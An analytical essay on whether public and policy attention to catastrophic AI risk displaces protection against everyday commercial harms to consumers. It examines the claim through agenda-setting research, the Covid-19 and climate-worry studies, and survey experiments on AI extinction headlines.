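# Does attention to catastrophic AI risk crowd out protection against everyday commercial harms to consumers?

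## The claim that catastrophic risk crowds out consumer protection

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people on different scales, and since 2023 researchers, companies and campaigners have argued over which harms governments should deal with first. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. For example, a small group might use an AI model to work out how to make a deadly pathogen. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

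Everyday commercial harm is a loss to buyers from routine business conduct. The American grocery-delivery company Instacart ran pricing experiments with AI. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, published an investigation of them in December 2025, and Instacart had stopped by early January. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites the case as evidence that people can pay inconsistent or worse prices without knowing it. Other everyday commercial harms include unclear limits on how much a subscriber may use an AI service per session, week or month, and cancellation pages built to wear customers down. Critics of personalised pricing, which sets a price for a particular buyer using data about that buyer, also consider it a harm of this kind and call it surveillance pricing.

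Some argue that attention to catastrophic AI risk leaves consumers less protected from everyday losses. In its strongest form, the argument is that the policy agenda (the problems officials are seriously working on at a given time) has room for few items, and catastrophic risk is uncertain and hard to legislate for. Laws against deceptive practices (statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase) already allow an official to act against a misleading price and help identifiable people this year. On this view, every hour spent on catastrophic risk gives up a nearly certain gain for a speculative one, and the firms that sell AI have good reason to welcome the trade. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the core of this argument in a 2023 essay for Undark. He allowed that society can in theory attend to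 both immediate and long-term concerns, but wrote that "in practice, money and attention are finite".

### Skew, crowding out and diversion

That argument runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The skew claim is that the division of attention between catastrophic risk and everyday consumer harms doesn't match a stated standard, such as the size of the harm or what the public worries about. Anyone who makes this claim has to measure attention and defend the standard, but doesn't have to show how the division came about.

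The crowding-out claim is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces the attention or action that consumer problems would otherwise receive, so testing it requires a counterfactual. A legislature that passes a law on frontier models but none on pricing might have passed no pricing law anyway, because retailers opposed it. Useful evidence would be a committee dropping a consumer bill to make room for one on catastrophic risk, an agency moving investigators from consumer harms to catastrophic risk, or an experiment in which reading about extinction lowers people's concern about other harms. Trends alone are weak evidence for or against the claim, because a single event, such as the launch of ChatGPT, can raise interest in every AI problem at once.

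The diversion claim is that companies promote talk of catastrophe to escape their present duties. Testing it requires evidence of companies' motives and conduct. What a company's lobbyists ask for, including any preemption (a federal law or order overriding state laws on the same subject), is stronger evidence than what its executives say in public. Even proof of intent would not show whether the tactic worked.

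Spending on catastrophic AI risk can be disproportionate without crowding out consumer protection. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, complain of "outsized resources" for work on catastrophic risk. As evidence, they cite in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That sum may well be disproportionate by some standard, but it crowds out consumer protection only if the donors would otherwise have funded it, and nothing suggests that they would.

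### What the critics say, and what they leave out

The best-known statement of the crowding-out claim comes from Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose "Gender Shades" research found bias in products of leading technology companies. Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that minimising existing harms by ranking hypothetical ones above them "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Buolamwini objects to the ranking, but supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and does not oppose work to prevent fatal AI systems. When Strickland asked about extinction in the interview *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini replied that the "x-risk" worth worrying about is the risk of being "excoded", Buolamwini's word for being harmed by AI systems.

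Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the crowding-out claim on BBC radio in November 2023, on the opening day of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. He said the summit was worthwhile, but that governments had to stop "proximate challenges" from being "crowded out" by speculative predictions. The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections* (2023) shows that he had election interference in mind. Fortune (2023) reported that Clegg also called public fears about AI a "moral panic" and warned against premature calls for regulation. This complicates the diversion claim, because one of the largest AI developers was playing down catastrophic risk and it too wanted regulators to hold back.

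In the same year, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It included a version of the diversion claim, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), also for AlgorithmWatch, is the fullest recent statement of that idea. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies answer evidence of harm by pointing to a larger future harm, much as tobacco companies answered it by asking for more research. The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them then observed. That September, the President of the European Commission repeated the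 extinction warning, and a few months later she pushed to water down much of the Act. These events are consistent with a strategy of diversion, but they are equally consistent with executives believing the warning and continuing to build because their rivals did. Kayser-Bril thinks opportunism is likelier than a plan agreed in secret.

Prices, quotas and subscription terms hardly appear on these critics' lists of harms. Buolamwini names false arrests, medical triage, loan refusals, and automated screening of job applicants and tenants. Calo names error, bias, surveillance, lost jobs, inequality and environmental damage. Kayser-Bril names discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes as the neglected problems. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The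 consumer version of the claim thus borrows an argument that its best-known advocates made about other victims, and their evidence does not automatically support it. A government could neglect facial recognition while vigorously enforcing subscription law, since the two involve different statutes and often different offices. If attention really is finite, the debate about algorithmic bias also competes with the debate about prices.

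Consumer Reports does name personalised pricing, hidden fees and manipulative cancellation, but it attributes weak protection to different causes: fragmented state laws and a federal government in retreat. It counts the January 2025 revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI safety as one sign of that retreat, so it does not seem to regard safety policy as a rival to consumer protection.

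People often describe the two sides as "short-term" and "long-term", but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives good reasons to avoid both labels. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and failures to control AI systems may do serious damage within a decade, if they have not already.

### Skewed by what standard?

If risks are judged by the harm they have already done, almost any time officials spend on extinction looks excessive, because AI has not caused a catastrophe on that scale. Buolamwini reasons this way when she calls existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". But by this standard, preparing for any disaster that had not yet happened would also have looked excessive.

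Comparing harms by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, tends to reverse the conclusion. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction; the mean was 16 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of the extinction of eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. At a thousandth of that probability, or one in 20,000, the expected loss is 400,000 lives, far more harm than overcharged subscriptions could plausibly cause.

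The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 with seven crew. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens humanity. Anyone who dismisses concern about catastrophic AI risk must therefore be almost certain that it is mistaken, and Price says *Nature*'s editors cannot have had the expertise to be that certain.

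Müller and Spielkamp reject the arithmetic for two reasons. They point out that surveys of researchers collect personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and that a calculation that counts endless future generations will outweigh any present concern whatever the facts. Price anticipates the first objection, replying that estimates for novel risks are always rough and that decision-makers who cannot avoid a choice have nothing better. The second hardly affects Price's calculation, which needs to count only people now alive. Another objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined disaster could justify anything. Price grants its force for tiny probabilities but replies that the ones experts give for AI are far from tiny.

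Price also asks why anyone should have to choose, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. But Price concedes that time and money are limited and that someone must allocate them. The reply therefore works against people who dismiss extinction risk, but it doesn't settle how to divide those resources. A regulator can take extinction risk seriously and still judge that its next free hour should go to misleading prices.

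That judgement falls under another standard, the value of one more official's time, which depends on how many people already work on a problem and what an extra person could achieve. A 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit, arguing that resources were scarce and other AI risks more urgent, though it also called it crucial that they understand the existential threat. The same reasoning could also favour work on catastrophic risk, since a government with two hundred consumer lawyers and one person able to test a frontier model might gain more from a second tester than from another lawyer.

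Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 American adults in autumn 2025, and 57 per cent said that current laws do not adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services. Respondents most often chose errors (45 per cent) and job losses (41 per cent) as the greatest risks. Among those who had encountered personalised pricing, 37 per cent reported a positive experience and 36 per cent a negative one. The questions covered only finance, so the answers do not show whether people worry more about consumer harms or catastrophic risks.

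Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, show what a careful measurement of skew involves. They took 684 federal AI documents, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026 and compared them with the ratings of 272 experts, who had scored from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of 24 risks. For each pairing of risk and sector they computed

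divergence = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share,

where the share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. To illustrate: if experts rate a sector 4 and a fifth of the documents on that risk mention it, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Finance and healthcare received less coverage than their ratings would suggest, while public administration and national security received comparatively high coverage. At first sight this favours the critics. But the collection leaves out general laws, consumer law among them, that apply to AI without being written for it, and most divergences come out positive by construction, which is why the authors treat the scores only as a ranking. Nor does the pattern pit catastrophe against consumers. Documents seldom mention the risks of many AI systems interacting, a favourite topic of safety researchers, and socioeconomic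 risks fare poorly as well.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the critics' case as a formal argument to test each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they advocate self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future developments. Another premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from those harms.

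The authors accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that fear of extinction attracted it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They observe that academics and civil-society figures signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussion by minimising risk rather than warning of catastrophe. They also see little sign of companies steering discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest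 models.

They argue that the linking premise fails because attention is not always zero-sum. They rely on evidence that Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023, which suggests that concern about present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They call the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice, for instance where removing bias from training data would help with present harms but not existential ones.

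Their case against the four effects is mostly persuasive, but it weakens the conclusion less than they suggest. Someone who gives up three of the effects can still argue from the fourth, or drop all four and argue, as Calo does, from a fixed budget of money and attention. Newsom's deepfake bills show that legislators did not ignore present harms, but not how many more such bills would have passed in a year without a fight over frontier models. Most of the examples also concern bias and deepfakes, so the claim about consumer protection goes largely untested. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

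### Public worry, legislative time and agency staff

Much of the disagreement about whether attention is zero-sum arises because people use "attention" to mean several different resources. Of these, public worry expands most easily. A person can fear a pandemic made with AI and resent a hidden fee at the same time, and a vivid story about one AI danger may make people readier to believe in others. Polls and search trends, including Grunewald's search data, measure this kind of attention.

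Media and legislative time is more limited. Newspapers and committees can handle only so many problems at once, a limit that scholars of agenda-setting call carrying capacity. But a single hearing on AI can cover several harms, and a problem that increases the total time given to AI may bring attention to other AI problems too.

The conflict is plainest over agency staff and money, because an investigator who spends the week on one file does not spend it on another. But hiring engineers for a new institute that tests frontier models takes staff from a consumer agency only if the finance ministry or the legislature funds the institute by cutting the agency, or if the two recruit from the same small pool of experts. Bristow and colleagues record the critics' complaint that talk of existential risk distracts "regulators, academics, and funders", and note that people on the other side dispute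 the imbalance. These groups draw on different budgets, so one foundation's loss of interest in consumer harms would be little evidence that a consumer agency had dropped a case over a misleading subscription.

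## How problems compete for a place on policy agendas

Researchers were studying how problems compete for attention decades before the debate about AI. They broadly agree that attention is scarce, but disagree about whose attention is limited and whether attention to one problem reduces or increases attention to others.

### How public concern rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first conditions are bad, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public, and for a while people are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage they learn what a solution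 would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements many of them like. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars that millions of people want to keep driving. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, usually while a newer problem is entering its second stage. Finally, the old problem gets only slight and occasional attention for a long period.

In this account, cost and boredom start the decline in concern about an older problem, and a newer problem speeds it up. So if concern about one problem falls while concern about another rises, the second problem may have contributed little to the fall.

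Downs also noticed that institutions created during a wave of public concern can outlast it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for the 1960s "War on Poverty", was still running programmes in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government reorganisation peaks when public concern is at its height or just after. Consumer protection already has agencies and statutes, while governments are only now building institutions for catastrophic AI risk. A short burst of alarm may therefore matter more for catastrophic risk than for consumer protection, whose agencies can carry on without it.

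Downs thought that the problems most likely to go through the issue-attention cycle have three features: they hurt a minority, they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting. Misleading subscription terms clearly have the last two, since sellers profit from them and cancellation pages are dull. The first fits less well because an overcharge may affect a large part of the population, though each person's loss is too small to hold much attention.

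The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, gave competition a larger role. They argued that problems compete for attention in several "public arenas", such as the press, legislative committees and charitable foundations. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can deal with at once, which depends on resources such as a newspaper's column space, a committee's hearing days or a foundation's money. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another, as when press stories lead to a hearing that leads to more press stories. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the result as a hierarchy in which a few problems become very prominent, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep promoting them, and most stay at the margins. Consumer protection plausibly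 belongs in the middle group, because it has its own lawyers, officials and campaigning organisations.

Hilgartner and Bosk thought that a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place on the agenda. Everyday commercial harms lack that drama, so they would be at a disadvantage even if nobody had ever warned that AI could cause extinction. News about wars, elections and crime would still have kept an unclear usage quota off the front page.

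### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation of what turns public concern into law. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream consists of the conditions that people have come to see as problems. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which advocates can join the three streams.

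Most opportunities to change policy pass unused, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), because attention often jumps to another problem before officials can develop a solution from scratch. Advocates do better if they prepare a solution in advance and wait for attention to turn to the problem.

A surge of alarm about AI could therefore help or hurt a consumer bill. A legislator with a finished bill on AI pricing might pass it while colleagues are eager to act on AI, even if their main fear is catastrophe. A legislator who had collected many complaints but not yet drafted a bill would probably see colleagues move on before the draft was ready. People could easily blame the catastrophe debate for that second outcome, even though the bill failed because it wasn't ready in time.

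### Zhu's test of competition in the news

The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu expressed competition between issues as an equation in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). Zhu started from the limited supply of news space. An American network's evening broadcast then had about 22 minutes excluding commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Audiences had limits too, naming on average no more than four or five important problems even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

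For an issue with one rival, Zhu's model comes to

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P.

Here P is the percentage of the public who call the issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name the rival. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. All values on the right side of the equation are from the previous week. The first term represents recruitment, in which people who were worrying about the rival switch to the issue because of news about it. The second represents defection, in which people switch to the rival because of news about it. b and c measure the strength of these effects. If attention is zero-sum, both should be positive for every pair of issues.

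Zhu tested this on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991 and 16 national polls. The deficit and the war did compete for public concern. Deficit stories drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war stories drew it away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied armies gathered. But news about either the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters on both subjects often speculating about the damage to the economy.

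Zhu concluded that zero-sum competition is the rule, with exceptions, because four of the six relationships fitted it. However, two of those four were not statistically significant. The poll question also tilts the results towards zero-sum competition, because respondents had to name the *most important* problem. Someone who switches from the deficit to the war may be just as worried about the deficit as before. With only 16 polls for 48 weeks, Zhu also had to estimate most of the weekly values by drawing straight lines between polls.

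The exception may be a better guide to AI than the rule, because many AI problems, like war and recession, have a link that reporters can explain in a sentence. They often involve the same companies and products. Zhu also cites research on news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of these illnesses was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Survey experiments with headlines can directly test whether a frightening story about AI raises or lowers concern about other AI harms.

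### Leaders take problems in turn, specialists work in parallel

A government has many more people working on problems than a newspaper's front page has stories. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their account of policy change on this difference. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) begins with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people try to reach their goals but have limited attention and ability to calculate. A person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, which Simon called serial processing. An organisation can also divide its work among many people who handle different problems at once, which is parallel processing.

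In American government, Congress as a whole and the president deal with prominent issues one or a few at a time. Most other issues stay with what political scientists call policy subsystems, the small communities of committee members, agency officials, lobbyists and experts who specialise in one field. Thousands of these issues can move forward at once because each has its own specialists. The specialists bargain and adjust, and policy changes slowly.

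Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for a policy subsystem dominated by one interest, and they think such a monopoly depends on a widely accepted image of the policy. Civilian nuclear power had one while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents weakened it by drawing attention to danger and environmental damage, which gave outsiders a reason to get involved. When enough outsiders get involved, an issue moves from specialists to top political leaders, and policy can change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium".

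Baumgartner and colleagues use crime as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and specialists again handled crime policy. Baumgartner and colleagues think a problem must reach the top of the agenda before policy can change greatly, but reaching it doesn't guarantee such a change, since opponents often weaken a reform once the decisions begin.

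The same theory explains how attention to one problem can keep officials from acting on another, even if no one intends it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, describe a "crowding effect". Attending to a problem almost always uses up agenda space, so evidence that would have led to action in a quiet year may not in a busy one. For example, public health may deteriorate while officials concentrate on tax fairness. By the time they turn to public health, it may need major repair, and trouble may be building up in the management of public lands. This is the best theoretical support for the crowding-out claim.

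But according to Jones and Baumgartner, the effect should be weak where agencies can keep adjusting policy within the laws they already have, though major advances need the president, Congress or the courts.

An agency can enforce existing consumer law without a place on the legislature's agenda. Suppose a company advertises an AI subscription with a quota that it does not honour. If the law already forbids deceptive practices, the agency's lawyers can open an investigation in the same week that the head of government gives a speech about extinction, as long as they have staff and their director's approval. A new statute, such as a ban on personalised pricing, does need a place on the agenda, because it requires committee time, votes and leaders willing to use their influence. If attention to catastrophic risk crowds out consumer protection, it should therefore affect new statutes first and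 routine enforcement last.

This reassurance has limits. Legislatures set agencies' budgets and political leaders usually choose the people who run them, so prolonged neglect by politicians will eventually affect investigators' work. Subsystems can also favor the businesses they regulate. An agency may keep opening cases out of public view and still be timid, and if only specialists deal with a problem, there may never be enough outside pressure to change this.

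Baumgartner and colleagues observe that US states can sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda. A state legislature might take up a consumer bill that Congress lacks time to consider, unless federal law preempts state action.

*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a crisis at the top of the policy agenda affects lawmaking in other fields. It compares social, environmental and morality policy, which differ in how close they are to economic matters. Economic crises made large policy changes less likely in the fields furthest from the economy, where policy moved in small steps instead. The few large changes were unusually extreme.

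That is roughly what Jones and Baumgartner would expect if a crisis uses up leaders' time. But a recession also leaves governments with less money and changes what voters want from them, so the result does not isolate the effect of attention. Warnings about AI have also taken far less of leaders' time than a recession does. Finally, policy fields close to a crisis may behave quite differently from remote ones, and consumer problems with AI products are close to the debate about AI.

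### Share and amount

People who try to measure crowding out often count hearings, articles or bills. The result depends heavily on whether they report each issue's share of the total or the number of items about it.

A hypothetical legislative committee spends 4 days on AI hearings in its first year, 3 on consumer problems and 1 on catastrophic risk. In the second year it spends 20 days, 6 on consumer problems and 14 on catastrophic risk. The consumer share falls from 75 per cent to 30 per cent, even though the time spent on consumer problems doubles.

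Neither figure shows whether crowding out happened, though a critic will quote the first and a defender the second. Measuring it requires an estimate of C, the number of days the committee would have spent on consumer problems in the second year if nobody had raised the subject of catastrophe. Crowding out is then C − 6 days.

- If C is 10, perhaps because complaints about chatbot subscriptions were pouring in anyway, consumer problems lost 4 days even though their time doubled.
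- If C is 4, because fear of catastrophe was what made the committee interested in AI at all, they gained 2 days even though their share fell by more than half.

The observed numbers are the same in both cases, so only evidence about the committee's reasons and plans, or a comparison with similar committees, can help estimate C.

If the committee sat for 100 days in both years, the 16 extra days on AI replaced 16 days on other subjects, and some of those days might have been about airline fees or gym memberships. Consumer problems could then have received less time overall even though the time for AI consumer problems doubled, and a count of AI hearings alone would not show the loss.

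Jones and Baumgartner also observe that it is fairly easy to get a hearing from government and much harder to get a policy out of it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise treats adoption as a separate step, in which officials choose one idea over its competitors and formally make it policy. Six days of hearings that lead to no law may help consumers less than one afternoon of hearings that leads to one. Counts of state AI bills are also a weak guide to what becomes law, because legislators introduce many bills that they do not expect to pass.

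### Did Covid-19 displace concern about climate change?

The best-studied parallel to the dispute about AI is the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 a frightening new threat arrived within weeks, and researchers could check what happened to people's concern about an older one.

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. The "finite pool of attention" hypothesis makes the same prediction about attention. Worry and attention are easy to confuse, but one can change without the other. For example, someone may go a month without reading or posting about climate change and still be as worried about it as before.

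In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested the two hypotheses separately, using social media as one measure of attention. They considered the existing evidence on worry inconclusive, so they used Covid-19 as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that changes one thing sharply enough for them to study its effects. The pandemic was suitable because it suddenly gave people a large new worry and was not caused by climate change.

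As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention to threats, but they found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found the same pattern for terrorism. The researchers found that people saw some similarity between Covid-19 and climate change, so the pandemic might have kept them worried about the climate by reminding them of it. That explanation is less likely to apply to terrorism, which presumably has less in common with a virus, yet worry about terrorism did not fall either.

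The finding about attention has other possible explanations. Covid-19 kept people at home, stopped climate marches and filled the news, and any of these could have reduced the number of posts about climate change even if people's attention has no fixed limit. Other research from the pandemic is mixed on whether worry about the virus reduced engagement with climate change.

The finding about worry is easier to apply to AI. If living through a pandemic did not crowd out people's worry about the climate, warnings of a future AI catastrophe are unlikely to crowd out their annoyance at hidden fees.

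The attention result still gives the critics some support, because politicians often respond to what people are talking about this month, and a bill can lose its place on the agenda while public worry stays level. Polls that show steady concern about everyday AI harms are therefore good evidence against a finite pool of worry, but much weaker evidence about what a legislature has had time for. However, Covid-19 dominated public life in a way that catastrophic AI risk has not, so talk of AI extinction probably could not draw as much attention away from everyday harms as the pandemic drew from climate change in 2020.

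### Signs of crowding out and of independent neglect

Officials may also neglect consumer problems for reasons unrelated to attention to catastrophic AI risk. Sellers may have lobbied well, the losses may have been too small and scattered to anger anyone, or a new government may dislike regulation. In a count of hearings or bills, this neglect can look very much like crowding out, but other evidence should distinguish the two.

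One problem can crowd out another only if both need the same limited resource at about the same time, such as one committee's calendar or one team of investigators. If a pricing bill and a frontier-model bill went to different committees with different staff, they could have competed only later, for votes on the floor or the attention of party leaders. Where two problems did need the same resource, somebody probably made a trade, and trades leave records, such as a reassigned hearing date or a draft from which the sponsor cut the consumer clauses to save the rest.

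Timing can also help show whether crowding out has occurred. If legislators had been rejecting similar pricing bills for years before the warnings about extinction, the warnings cannot explain the early rejections and may not explain the later ones. Crowding out should also ease when public alarm fades. Downs expected such alarm to fade on its own, so researchers may be able to see whether consumer bills then fare better.

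A rough test is to compare a legislature that has taken up catastrophic AI risk with one that never has. If consumer bills do just as badly in the second, something else is probably holding them back. If they do better there, party control or the strength of local retailers might still explain the difference, so the comparison works best between legislatures that are otherwise alike. Jones and Baumgartner's theory also implies that, with the same level of complaints, consumer bills should fail more often in a legislature's crowded sessions than in its quiet ones, whichever issues fill the agenda.

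New statutes depend more on leaders' time than other kinds of consumer protection do, so crowding out would not easily explain why an agency stops bringing cases while its legislature keeps passing consumer laws. A change in the agency's budget or leadership would be a more likely explanation, unless the agency had moved its own investigators to work on catastrophic risk.

Some of the evidence could suggest that attention to catastrophic AI risk helps consumers. For example, if legislators took up AI because they feared a catastrophe and then passed a rule on subscription prices in the same bill, consumers would have gained a law they might otherwise have waited years for.

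## Survey experiments and news counts on AI risk

The Covid-19 research used a real event to test the finite pool of worry. Experiments can test the idea more directly for AI, because researchers decide who reads a frightening story about extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not pick one afterwards to suit the results.

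Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate dangers, and the third only about AI's benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions to see whether the earlier results held up.

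The table shows how the average ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value accounts for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
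|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
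| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The simplest distraction claim predicts that this added worry would produce a matching fall in the ratings of immediate risks, but the capability ratings show no such fall. Steady concern about immediate harms is evidence against that claim only because worry about catastrophe rose.

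The June figures give a rough limit on how much displacement could have gone unnoticed. The unadjusted P values imply a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.22 for the change in immediate-risk capability on the five-point scale, and −0.11 to 0.39 on the ten-point scale. If each point of added concern about catastrophe had reduced concern about immediate harms by a point, the ratings would have fallen by 0.25 and 0.31. Both falls are well outside the intervals, and falls half that size are outside them too. A smaller fall, such as a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, is still possible.

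One result supports the critics. In May, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value was just above the usual significance threshold. The June replication found no such drop (the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.40), and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June study could not detect an effect confined to British readers. The May participants also rated immediate harms as more likely after reading about extinction, so their concern did not fall on every measure.

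In June, participants generally considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, but gave both kinds of risk and AI's benefits similar scores for impact. Many of them probably gave a high score to anything that sounded important, since it is hard to believe that people think biased software would matter as much as a catastrophe for humanity. If so, the impact question poorly distinguishes larger impacts from smaller ones.

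Hoes and Gilardi name ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate risks that worried people most. They do not discuss harms from prices, usage quotas or subscriptions. Applying their result to consumer protection therefore means assuming that annoyance at a hidden fee responds to talk of extinction in the same way as worry about losing a job. That assumption may be wrong, because an overcharge of a few dollars could look trivial next to extinction in a way that unemployment does not. Participants in these experiments had no chance to say whether it did.

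### From readers to institutions

By February 2024 all the participants, including the control group, had lived through months of public warnings about extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines. If the coverage of 2023 had already lowered concern about everyday harms, it would have done so equally in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the drop.

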